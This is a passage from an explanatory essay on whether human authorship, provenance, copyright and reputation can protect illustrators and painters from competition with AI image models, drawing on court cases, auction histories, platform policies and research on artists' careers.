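These reasons apply much better to a picture that someone hangs on a wall than to the inhaler diagram in a clinic's leaflet. Even if patients preferred a human-made diagram, they don't pay for it, so the clinic would need its own reason to spend more, such as a worry that an AI picture would make people distrust the leaflet.

Advertising is a less clear case. Zhang's results suggest that customers might think a little better of a brand that uses human work, but the brand gains only if customers know that it does and buy more as a result.

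Even when customers pay more for a picture because a person made it, the premium may be too small to cover the artist's fee. In an invented example, a gift shop sells a print for £20. It can make the picture with an image model for £10 in staff time, or pay an illustrator £600 for one that looks equally good. Customers will pay 5% more, or £21, if they know that a person drew it, and the shop sells the same number of prints either way.

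| Prints sold | Extra income from the 5% premium | Extra cost of the illustrator | Effect on the shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £20 | £590 | −£570 |
| 200 | £200 | £590 | −£390 |
| 590 | £590 | £590 | £0 |
| 2,000 | £2,000 | £590 | +£1,410 |

To break even, the shop would need a premium of nearly 15% if it sold 200 prints, but 2% would be enough if it sold 2,000. So a small human premium can support an illustrator whose picture sells in large numbers, such as the cover of a popular book, if readers know and care who drew it. It offers little support to an illustrator whose picture appears once on a small company's website.

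The premium helps even less if a painter sells each picture only once. Suppose she needs £600 for three days' work and a similar AI picture costs £40. A 5% premium would let her charge £42. If buyers paid in line with the judgments of Horton and colleagues' participants, who valued AI-labelled pictures 62% lower than human ones, she could charge about £105. She needs fifteen times the price of the AI picture. The label experiments mostly compare an AI with an unnamed human, and few people will pay that much for a painting just because a human made it. Painters who get such prices usually have buyers who want a picture by them in particular.

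## Whether human authorship can be proved and owned

Most buyers can't tell by looking whether a person made a picture, so they rely on what the seller tells them. But a seller who used an image model can easily lie and say the picture was drawn by hand.

### How false claims drive out honest sellers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that visitors to an online shop will pay £30 for a print if they are sure a person drew it, and £20 if they are sure a model made it. While every seller is honest, prints labelled "hand-drawn" sell for £30. Then some sellers start putting the label on AI prints. Once buyers realise that a quarter of the labels are false, they will pay only £27.50 for a labelled print, because there is a one-in-four chance that it is worth £20 to them.

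Honest illustrators have now lost a quarter of their premium, but lying still earns £7.50 more than telling the truth, so others start to lie too. When half the labels are false, the price falls to £25. An illustrator who needs £26 a print to keep drawing then gives up, which raises the share of false labels and lowers the price again. Eventually nearly every label is false, and a labelled print sells for about £20.

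The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars whose faults only the seller knows. It happens when buyers know that fraud is common but can't tell which sellers are lying. If buyers never suspect fraud, the price stays at £30 and the liars take some of the illustrators' customers. To prevent either outcome, proof that a person made the picture has to be easy for someone who drew it to provide and hard for anyone else to fake.

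### Labels and bans on platforms

In September 2026 the portfolio site ArtStation switched on its NoAI tag for every project, old and new. The tag states that AI developers may not train on the work. ArtStation also began working with the internet company Cloudflare to block AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that the company admitted no measure can make public artwork impossible to scrape.

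These measures address training, so they don't help an art director who wants to know whether an applicant drew her own portfolio. ArtStation has a CreatedWithAI label for that purpose, but it conceded that the label and its filters had not stopped AI images from swamping the site. It promised better tools but didn't describe them or give a date.

Such labels usually depend on the person who uploads the picture. Adobe asks contributors to its stock library to tick a box if they used generative AI, according to its *Generative AI content guidelines*. A dishonest contributor can leave the box blank without consequence unless somebody checks.

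Foley (2026) reports in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that some ArtStation users asked why the site doesn't ban AI art. Other marketplaces do. Flipped Normals removes AI content even when the seller is giving it away (Thacker, 2025). *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that creators on the Chinese site Graffiti Kingdom became more active after it prohibited AI art, and attributes this to their seeing the ban as a sign of commitment to human work. But a site still has to recognise AI art to enforce a ban. Barton (2026), in *Only Hands*, describes an Irish pub next to an art college that faces the same problem after putting up a sign refusing AI-made flyers. If a band swears that its drummer drew the flyer, the landlord can only guess from looking at it whether that is true.

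### Embedded markers and detection software

Under the C2PA standard, software can attach to an image file a record of how the image was made. According to OpenArt (2026), which sells AI image tools, Instagram and other platforms can read this record and add an AI label before the uploader decides whether to disclose AI use, so the label doesn't rely on the uploader's honesty.

A screenshot does not copy the record attached to an image file. Some developers also hide a signal in the pixels, which survives cropping and compression better than the record does, though heavy editing can destroy it. People who run a downloadable model on their own computer can often switch off both the record and the signal.

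Even permanent markers would show only that certain pictures came from AI. An illustrator needs evidence that hers didn't, and a missing marker is very weak evidence of that. A drawing program that records her edits provides stronger evidence, although she could have used it to trace an AI image.

Detection software estimates from the picture alone whether a model made it. Suppose an illustration prize attracts 1,000 entries, 900 by people and 100 made with AI. The organisers use a detector that catches 95% of AI images and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It flags 95 AI images and 45 human ones, so nearly a third of the flagged artists are innocent. Real detectors may be better or worse than this. A dishonest entrant can also run a picture through the detector before submitting it and alter it until it passes.

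### Sketches, process videos and certificates

Many artists try to prove that they made a picture by posting sketches or a timelapse, a sped-up video of the work in progress, but this doesn't always help. Revoy (2026) collected dozens of comments in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* from people who thought AI had made his comics and artworks. He makes every piece by hand and shares timelapses, but he still gets such comments.

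Revoy has published art online for more than 20 years and says that developers trained models on it without his consent. If so, his style may look like AI output partly because models learned from it, and viewers then treat the resemblance as evidence that he used AI.

Accusing an artist of using AI takes a few seconds, but answering the accusation takes much longer. An illustrator has to record her screen, save her early versions and reply to strangers, all without pay. She can't record the process after a drawing is finished. She may also be unable to show how she designed a character for an unannounced game. Clients nervous about complaints might avoid artists whose work looks AI-generated, and a beginner may never learn that this is why she didn't get the job.

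Evidence of how a picture was made is still better than a label, because it takes some effort to fake. A layered file in which the artist tried three positions for an arm and abandoned two is hard to invent. But such evidence is getting easier to fake. Since 2024, a free program called Paints-Undo has been able to take a finished picture and generate the steps someone might have taken to paint it. Drawing live in front of the client would be more convincing, but it isn't practical for every £300 commission.

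Certification makes a third party responsible for checking. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, runs a "Human Authored" mark for books that relies on the writer's signed declaration. A similar mark for pictures would be cheap, and artists who lied would be breaking a contract, but someone would still have to catch them. Proper inspection costs more. A £150 fee to examine an artist's files and watch her draw would be 3% of the price of a £5,000 mural but half the price of a £300 drawing.

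### Paying artists to copy AI images

A picture can pass all of these tests and still have started as an AI image. On 4 December 2026, TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* described people who generate images, music or designs and then hire professionals to remake them. Some are happy with the model's output but want a person to be involved in making the work. One company, Art & See, turns customers' AI images into physical art.

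The article compares this to "human washing", a term for brands that exploit the appeal of human craft, sometimes while disguising their own use of AI. A customer who orders a painting of his own AI image for his living room isn't deceiving anyone. But a dealer who sells the same painting as the artist's own idea misleads the buyer about its provenance (the record of who made a work, how, and who has owned it). Nothing in the canvas would reveal that the painting was based on an AI image, and a video of the artist at work would be genuine because she did paint it.

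Whether such a painting deserves a human premium depends on what the buyer values. It will satisfy someone who wants an object that an artist touched, but not someone who wants to know why the painter chose to show the harbour at dawn, because the painter copied that detail from the model's image.

This work might bring artists new income, since some of these customers would never have commissioned a painting otherwise. But TechRadar's article is a journalist's account of something she has started to notice, and it doesn't indicate how common the work is or what it pays.

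### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image models to mark generated content in a machine-readable form, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to new systems and since 2 December 2026 to those already on the market. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary set of practical steps for complying.

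People who sell art have far lighter duties. Since 2 August, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake has had to disclose it. The Act defines a deep fake as AI content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear genuine. A realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs would count, but a watercolour of a dragon wouldn't. If a deep fake is obviously artistic, the artist only has to disclose the use of AI in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

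So Article 50 doesn't require someone who sells AI dragon prints to tell customers how he made them. Customers can't find out from the provider's marker either, because it isn't visible on a paper print. If he claims to have painted the dragons himself, he is breaking consumer law on misleading customers, which applied long before the AI Act, but the authorities have the same difficulty as everyone else in proving that he didn't paint them.

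### Who owns an AI image

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by trying to register a picture that listed his machine as the sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and the courts agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Mills, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, 2026).

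Thaler's case was easy because he claimed no creative part in the picture. Most users do contribute something. In a report of January 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author, since the model determines how they are turned into a picture. Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this. But a user can own her creative arrangement of several AI images, original changes she makes by hand, and any drawing of her own that remains visible in the result. Someone who edits a generated picture region by region, circling a vase and then a curtain, may also have done enough, but the Office said this depends on the case.

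A more generous British statute from 1988 gives 50 years of protection to computer-generated works that have no human author. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection, and it is unclear how well the rule fits image models.

The American rule gives some clients a reason to hire an illustrator even if the AI picture looks just as good. Suppose a toymaker can get a mascot from an image model for £40 or from an illustrator for £600, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a rival will copy an unprotected mascot and take £10,000 of its profit. The expected loss is £1,000, so the AI mascot really costs £1,040. Publishers and games companies, which often sell a character on mugs and T-shirts, are in a similar position. (Trade mark law can protect a mascot too, but mainly against uses that would confuse customers.)

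The clinic with the inhaler leaflet has no such worry, and would probably be pleased if another clinic copied its diagram. *Artists are losing work, wages, and hope*, an article about artists being replaced, points out that clients and employers use AI images in many contexts despite the lack of copyright. The rule therefore protects illustrators best where clients already had a reason to pay for distinctive work.

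Even the toymaker could generate its mascot and pay an illustrator £150 to change the face and costume, rather than commission the whole design. That would give it a copyright in her changes. An exact hand-painted copy wouldn't help, because American law gives no new copyright for skilful copying without some originality. The toymaker could also lie to the Copyright Office about who drew the mascot, and the Office can't check this any better than the organisers of an illustration prize can.

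### Why an artist can't own a style

Copyright protects an artist's particular expression, but not the ideas and methods behind it. If Chris Haughton owned flat shapes, strong colours and big round eyes, he could stop thousands of other people from making picture books, and artists who used those features before him could stop him. A picture that closely copies the owl in *A Bit Lost* may infringe his copyright, but a new squirrel in the same style generally doesn't, whether a student or a model made it.

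This rule developed when imitating a style took years of practice and an imitator could produce only so many pictures. Image models have removed both limits, which is a serious argument for changing the law. But a law that covered style would also apply to human artists, and large companies could afford to enforce it against illustrators much more easily than illustrators could afford to enforce it against them.

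Artists have also tried legal claims other than copyright infringement. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists complained about pictures that users generated "in the style" of named artists, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists claims of copyright infringement, false endorsement (implying that someone approves of a product) and trade dress (which can protect a distinctive commercial look). The last two depend on what the public believes about a picture's origin, so they are poorly suited to cases where a client knows it is using an imitation.

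Platforms can be stricter than the law. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* forbids contributors to Adobe's stock library from using artists' names or "in the style of" in their prompts for AI images. Adobe can check a picture's title and keywords, but it can hardly check a prompt typed into another company's model. A user can also get much the same result by supplying one of the artist's pictures as a reference.

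### The lawsuits over training

Even if artists can't own a style, they may still be able to object to developers copying their pictures to train models. By 31 August 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) had counted 139 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. In most of them the main defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. No judge has yet ruled on fair use in any of the three leading image cases.

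Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in the first of these lawsuits. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick let a claim over training proceed. Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that he doubted every picture a model makes must infringe just because the training material did. In August 2024 he also found it plausible that the model itself is an infringing copy. JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, notes that this depends on whether the model contains the artists' works in some form. The next major hearing is on 17 February 2027, following a three-month delay reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

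The photo agency Getty Images is suing Stability AI in Britain and America. In the British case, it dropped its claim over training during the trial. *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that Getty had admitted it had no evidence the training took place in the UK. Getty then argued that the finished model was an illegal import, because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025. Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) explains that the court regarded the model as a set of numbers derived from the photographs, which did not contain stored copies of them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point, over early outputs that reproduced its watermarks.

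In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge let Getty appeal because she thought reasonable lawyers could differ over what "infringing copy" means. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the case was going before the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, developers could no longer avoid British copyright law simply by training abroad. Getty's American case is moving much more slowly, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) gives a trial date of January 2028.

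In a case about music, a Munich court took the opposite view from the High Court. It compared an AI model to an MP3, which also discards some detail but still contains the song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court held that the model copies a work if people can get the work back out. That test may not help most illustrators, because image models mainly reproduce pictures that appeared many times in the training data, and an obscure drawing that appeared once may be impossible to recover.

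Disney, Universal and Warner Bros have a simpler complaint, that Midjourney not only trained on their characters but also sends subscribers pictures of them. Copyright covers a distinctive character such as Superman, so the studios don't need to own a style. In June 2026 the court refused to make the studios reveal every prompt they had tried while preparing the case. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, worries that this makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. Midjourney asked for a review of the ruling. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reported that in July Midjourney also asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it is liable for what its users do. Even if the judge agrees, the studios can still argue that Midjourney copied the characters itself.

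### Harm to the market for the originals

Among legal questions, fair use bears most directly on whether image models take artists' work. A model can hurt the market for a picture by reproducing it, by being trained on it without a paid licence, or by flooding the market with different pictures that compete with it. This third harm, often called market dilution, matters most to illustrators.

American judges disagree about whether dilution counts against fair use. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use (Wallis, 2025). He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. (Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books.) Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison in a case against Meta. He thought dilution could often defeat a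 fair use defence, but the authors suing Meta had offered hardly any evidence of it, so Meta won. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes a case about direct competition, which the legal research firm Ross lost after using Thomson Reuters' summaries of court rulings to train a rival, non-generative research tool.

Visual artists now have better evidence than the writers in Chhabria's case did, such as the fall of about a third in sales of human-made pictures at the stock library that admitted AI images. But that fall shows harm from competition with AI images, and a model trained only on licensed pictures might have caused the same fall. If an illustrator had 200 drawings among billions of training pictures, leaving hers out would also have made almost no difference to the model or to her losses.

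Artists as a group have a much stronger argument, because without their pictures there would be no model. The February hearing in Andersen's case is therefore especially important, since Orrick will also consider whether she and the others can sue on behalf of a whole class of artists. If he refuses, each artist may have to prove her own losses. Artists whose names users have typed into thousands of prompts would be best placed to do this, because a model that had not been trained on their work could not have imitated them on request.

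## Whether reputation protects artists, and how they gain it

A rival can legally imitate an artist's style but can't truthfully sell the result as her work. Measuring what her name alone is worth would require seeing the same picture sold twice under different names. This occasionally happens with old paintings, when experts change their minds about who painted them.

### The same painting under a different name

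In October 2021 Christie's offered *The Adoration of the Kings* in an online sale as the work of somebody in Rembrandt's circle, and expected about $17,000. Some bidders suspected that Rembrandt had painted it himself, and the price reached $992,000. Two years later Sotheby's sold it as a Rembrandt for $13.8 million, according to Moynihan in *What's in a name*. The painting itself seems to have changed very little between the two sales. *A Rembrandt Rises Again*, from Sotheby's, describes X-rays, infrared images and inspections by scholars, but no restoration.

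The price rose fourteenfold, but Rembrandt's name added more than that, because the bidders in 2021 were already paying for the chance that he had painted the picture. If they thought it was worth $13.8 million as a Rembrandt and $17,000 otherwise, $992,000 was a fair price for about a one in fourteen chance that it was his.

However, only one buyer is known to have valued it at $13.8 million. According to The Art Newspaper's *Rediscovered paintings by Rembrandt and Canaletto fail to turbocharge London Old Master* (2023), an outside backer had promised before the auction to pay at least £10 million, and nobody bid against him. Some experts still reject the attribution. The conservator Jørgen Wadum complained that one king's robe was "almost uncomfortably reminiscent of Rembrandt". George Gordon of Sotheby's replied that the most likely explanation was that Rembrandt had painted it. A name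 adds value only if buyers believe the attribution. In 1963, three years after an art historian disputed it, the same panel failed to sell as a Rembrandt at £3,800, according to Sotheby's *Old Master & 19th Century Paintings Evening Auction*.

*Salvator Mundi*, a painting of Christ holding a crystal orb, rose far more in price but is much weaker evidence. It sold for £45 in 1958. In 2005 two dealers bought it for $1,175 at an estate sale in New Orleans, whose catalogue described it as "After Leonardo da Vinci". It sold as a Leonardo for $450.3 million in 2017.

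By then the *Salvator Mundi* looked very different. The panel had come apart into seven pieces during repairs, according to *Condition and Restoration*, by the restorer Dianne Modestini, on Salvator Mundi Revisited. Modestini then filled in losses in the face and hair, repainted most of the black background and covered up a first version of the thumb. Thomas Campbell, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum, posted that 85% of the painting was her work, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *The Leonardo Effect* (2019). Modestini insists that her retouching covers no original paint. The National Gallery in London had exhibited the picture, and Christie's told bidders that it had belonged to Charles I.

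The later sales are more informative, because every buyer thought he was getting a Leonardo, yet the price still rose sharply. This suggests that a name can make a picture valuable without coming close to settling its price. Salvator Mundi Revisited's *History of the Salvator Mundi* describes how the dealer Yves Bouvier bought the painting for $80 million in 2013. He sold it the next day for $127.5 million to Dmitry Rybolovlev, a Russian collector who believed Bouvier was acting as his agent. Four years later, after an intensive marketing campaign and a few small retouches, the price more than tripled.

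A painting can also lose its attribution after it is sold. In 2011 Sotheby's arranged the sale of *Portrait of a Gentleman*, supposedly by the Dutch painter Frans Hals, for $10.75 million. The sellers had paid €3 million for it the year before, according to a Court of Appeal judgment about who should bear the loss (Carr, 2020). After a laboratory declared it "undoubtedly a forgery", the buyer returned the picture and Sotheby's refunded him. Artdaily's *Investors must pay back Sotheby's over forged Frans Hals, court finds* reports that the trial judge still thought it a fine painting. The refund shows that the buyer didn't want the painting at that price without Hals's name, but it doesn't show how much he would have paid for it.

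Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers show how much a painting's price can depend on the name attached to it. About eight of his fakes had earned him close to $3 million, or roughly $370,000 each. In 1950 another of his "Vermeers" was auctioned, when everyone knew he had painted it. Time's *Art Not for Money* reports a bid of $800, one of the highest in the sale.

*Investing in art* found that, across six decades of auctions, doubt about an attribution lowered prices by between 50% and 80%, and that the discount grew as the link to the artist became more distant. The comparison is between different paintings, so part of the discount may exist because followers painted less well than their masters.

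None of these artists can make any more pictures. Fewer than twenty surviving paintings are accepted as Leonardo's. Most living artists lack his fame, and their work is less scarce.

### How artists get a name

Fraiberger, Sinatra and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying reputation and success in art*, traced the careers of 496,354 artists who exhibited between 1980 and 2016, in about 16,000 galleries and 7,600 museums. To measure an institution's prestige without asking for opinions, they recorded every time an artist exhibited at one institution and then at another. An institution ranked high if it exchanged many artists with others that ranked high. Because each rank depends on the others, a computer can start by giving every institution the same score and recalculate until the scores settle. The resulting ranks closely matched the prices of work by the artists each institution showed, although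 the calculation didn't use prices.

Fraiberger and colleagues then grouped artists by their first five exhibitions. A high start meant that the host institutions ranked, on average, in the top fifth, and a low start meant that they ranked in the bottom two-fifths.

| | High start | Low start |
|---|---|---|
| Still exhibiting ten years after the fifth exhibition | 39% | 14% |
| Latest five exhibitions in the top fifth, on average | 58.6% | 10.2% |
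| Average of artists' highest gallery prices | $193,064 | $40,476 |

The 10.2% of artists who rose from a low start to the top amount to just 240 people, and the figure overstates the chance of doing so. It covers only artists born between 1950 and 1990 who had at least ten exhibitions, so it leaves out everyone who gave up earlier. If only about 14% of those with a low start last long enough to be counted, then perhaps one or two in a hundred reach the top. Those who did usually got there within ten years, and had exhibited at a wider range of places early on.

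Fraiberger and colleagues also simulated artists' careers. In their first simulation, an artist's next venue depended only on where she was showing now, and everyone drifted towards institutions of middling prestige, which real artists didn't do. The simulation matched real careers only when the researchers made artists more likely to move to venues whose prestige was close to the average of their earlier shows. So two painters showing at the same mid-ranked gallery can have different prospects if one has already shown at the Guggenheim.

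This may reflect talent as well as reputation. ArtsJournal's *Identification please* (2018) objects that the link between early and later success doesn't explain why some artists succeeded early. Good curators might simply have picked better artists. Fraiberger and colleagues reply in part that artists from some countries were much less likely to start at prestigious venues, though talent presumably doesn't depend on where someone is born. That is a good reason to think access affects who gets a prestigious start, but it doesn't show how much the start itself helps. Fraiberger and colleagues also suggest that prestigious venues offer some places by lottery. Researchers could then measure the effect of a prestigious start by comparing the later careers of winners and losers.

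Whatever the cause, only about one in eight of the 31,794 artists in the group with at least ten exhibitions got this kind of start. The data stop years before the public had image models, so they can't show whether a prestigious record protects artists from these models.

### Why the best-known earn so much more

In Fraiberger and colleagues' data, half of the works at auction sold for less than $4,000, while the most expensive sold for $110.5 million. Differences in artists' ability alone can't plausibly explain a 27,000-fold gap in price.

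In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that people will pay extra for the best performers because several mediocre performances don't add up to one excellent one. If a performer can also reach a huge audience at little extra cost, a slight advantage in talent is worth a lot of money. Suppose one illustrator's covers sell 2% more copies than another's. Her advantage is worth £80 on a book that makes its publisher £4,000 and £20,000 on one that makes £1 million, although the cover takes her no longer to draw.

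Rosen's argument fits illustrators better than painters, because only one person can own an original painting. A painter's fame mostly raises the price of each work, as rich collectors compete for the few she makes.

In 1985 another economist, Moshe Adler, argued that stars can emerge even among equally talented artists. People enjoy art more when they know something about it, and they learn by reading about it and talking to others. This is easier when friends and newspapers already discuss the artist. Suppose two equally good painters have their first shows in the same week, and a popular critic happens to visit only one. More people then talk about that painter, which gives others a reason to learn about her too. Collectors have another reason to choose artists who are already popular, since they may want to sell the painting one day.

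Image models could strengthen both effects. A famous illustrator could license a model trained on her own drawings and serve a thousand clients instead of fifty, although clients who want something rare might then lose interest. As the number of pictures grows, people can look closely at a smaller share of them, so buyers may rely more on names they already know. There is little evidence yet for either prediction.

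### AI works sold under a name

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry picture of an imaginary man, for $432,500, after estimating that it would sell for $7,000 to $10,000. Obvious, a group of three young Frenchmen, had made the picture with a model trained on about 15,000 old portraits. They adapted code that a teenage artist, Robbie Barrat, had shared online, and signed the print with part of a formula from the algorithm.

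The buyer can hardly have been paying for an established reputation, because few people had heard of Obvious. The prices of the group's other pictures suggest he wasn't paying much for the portrait's appearance either. Earlier that year a collector had bought *Le Comte de Belamy*, from the same series, for about €10,000, and in 2019 Sotheby's sold *La Baronne de Belamy* for $25,000. Christie's had promoted *Edmond* as the first AI artwork in a major auction, and the buyer was probably paying mostly for that. Only one picture can be first, so its price is weak evidence of demand for others.

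Ai-Da, a humanoid robot devised by the British gallerist Aidan Meller, had similar success. Sotheby's sold its portrait of the computer scientist Alan Turing for about $1.1 million in November 2024, after expecting at most $180,000. It was the first work by a humanoid robot to sell at auction. Like Botto's *Err Hold*, the portrait was credited to a machine.

Christie's held an auction devoted to AI art in February and March 2025. Thousands of people signed an open letter asking it to cancel, because many of the works used models trained on copyrighted pictures without a licence. Christie's went ahead, and the 34 lots raised $728,784, somewhat more than it had expected, though nobody knows how many bidders the protest kept away.

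About half of that money went on two lots. A work by Refik Anadol, a Turkish-American artist, sold for $277,200, and one by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst sold for $94,500. New York's Museum of Modern Art had already given Anadol a long exhibition, and Herndon and Dryhurst had shown in the Whitney Biennial, a major survey of American art. So the artists whose works sold for the most had already been recognized by prestigious institutions, much as successful painters are. Two lots are too few to separate the effect of that recognition from the appeal of the works.

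Anadol now has his own venue, Dataland in Los Angeles. Its exhibition *Machine Dreams: Rainforest* opened in June 2026 and runs until the end of January 2027, according to Art Basel. Visitors buy a ticket to stand in rooms full of moving images, an experience they couldn't reproduce at home with a prompt. They pay for the place and the occasion, and perhaps for Anadol's name, rather than for a scarce object.

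These sales are good evidence that an artist who uses AI can have a valuable reputation, but they don't show that AI makes a reputation easier to gain.

### Illustrators with a style and freelancers with a rating

Some illustrators say they are doing better than ever. Paul Ryding told Creative Boom that his 25th year as a freelancer had been his best and that he was turning down projects. Ryding advertises his work as handcrafted and reminds clients that even if they don't care where a picture comes from, "audiences do". Tom Robinson, co-founder of the agency Handsome Frank, said the agency had never been busier. AI Central describes other agencies taking on artists who make woodblock prints and linocuts.

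This doesn't show that a distinctive style protects illustrators in general, because agencies choose artists who are already in demand and have a commercial reason to sound confident. Kyle Webster, an illustrator who used to work for Adobe, told Creative Boom that most of the freelancers without agents he had met at six conferences were struggling. Sasha Lsrblst was seriously thinking of doing something else after 16 years as an illustrator, even though he has worked for Adobe, Shake Shack and Universal. Being busy doesn't guarantee a good income either, since Lisa Sheehan had more work than ever while budgets had stayed flat or fallen.

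On Upwork, a strong record gave image freelancers no clear protection, but having a high rating is different from being sought out by name. A client whose five-star logo designer is on holiday hires another five-star designer, while a publisher waits for an illustrator whose books children ask for. Similarly, the artists who cut their uploads most on Pixiv were the most productive, but not necessarily the most admired.

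Image models may even make ratings less useful. A buyer who hires a stranger online has to commit before seeing the picture, so a good rating reduces the risk of wasting money. With a model, the buyer sees the picture first and can discard it, having spent almost nothing. That might help explain why the more successful freelancers on Upwork lost work too.

As a form of reputation, a style falls somewhere between a rating and a name. It attracts clients who want a specific illustrator, but a model can imitate it. The art director Amber Day told Creative Boom that her clients now care more about message and voice than drawing style, because styles have become so easy to replicate. Ryding's style may not protect him for long if a magazine wants only the look of his pictures, but an imitation is useless to a magazine that wants to tell its readers he drew the cover.

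### Where established artists come from

Even if reputation protects established artists, image models may still threaten beginners. Illustrators usually start with small, dull jobs, such as spot drawings for a trade magazine. Through these jobs, a beginner pays her rent while she improves, learns to handle a brief, and meets art directors who may later give her a cover. A client who uses an image model for the spot drawings saves perhaps £80, and has no reason to consider how future cover artists will get their start.

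A small rise in the share of illustrators who give up each year could nearly halve the number who become experienced. In a made-up group of 1,000 graduates, if 80% of those still working carry on each year, about 107 are left after ten years. If losing routine jobs lowers that rate to 75%, only about 56 are left. Clients looking for a well-known name would not notice the difference for most of the decade.

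Fine artists have relied on commercial work too. Edward Hopper sold one painting at the Armory Show in New York in 1913 and did not sell another for ten years. He disliked illustrating magazines but made his living from it until a successful gallery show in 1924 allowed him to stop. Andy Warhol drew shoes for advertisements before he became famous as a painter.

It is hard to say how many painters' careers today depend on commissions that a model could take. In a 2016 survey of about 2,000 English visual artists for Arts Council England, average income was £16,150, of which £6,020 came from their art, and about two-thirds had another job. But those figures don't show how many drew for clients rather than teaching or working in a shop.

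Other jobs can support an artist just as well. Sol LeWitt worked at the Museum of Modern Art's front desk and bookshop, where his fellow employees included the artists Robert Ryman and Dan Flavin. Fraiberger and colleagues' results also suggest that a gallery career depends on showing in the right places early, and drawing for a trade magazine does little to help with that. So losing routine commissions would probably hurt future painters less than future illustrators, who would depend on those commissions for income, training and introductions to clients.

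Beginners may also find new ways to build a reputation. Someone who can't afford to animate a whole film might make one with an image model and get noticed for the story, though she would be competing for attention with everyone else who has the same tool.

Fewer beginners might not lead to fewer famous artists, because the number of famous artists probably depends more on how many shows galleries can hold and newspapers can review than on how many people try. But if beginners can't earn money from small jobs, more of those who last will be people whose families can support them, so famous artists could come from a narrower group.

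### Money for a few

In her Art Basel article, Anny Shaw warns of "an even more polarized cultural economy", in which money goes mainly to a few technology companies and a handful of internationally famous artists. She considers this a greater risk than AI replacing artists entirely.

The art market was very unequal before image models, so the existence of rich stars and poor beginners doesn't alone show that Shaw is right. A better test is what happens to artists in between, such as a painter who sells ten pictures a year for £2,000 each and earns the rest of her income illustrating textbooks. If publishers use a model for the textbook work instead, she may have to stop painting, even though her collectors still value authorship and none of them has bought an AI picture.

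Shaw's point about technology companies needs a qualification, because much of the money that illustrators lose would stay with their former clients. When a brewery replaces a £600 label with one that costs £40 in staff time, the illustrator loses £600, but the company that made the model gets only a small subscription fee. The brewery keeps most of the saving, or passes it on to its customers if competition forces it to cut prices. Technology companies could still earn a great deal by collecting small fees from millions of users.
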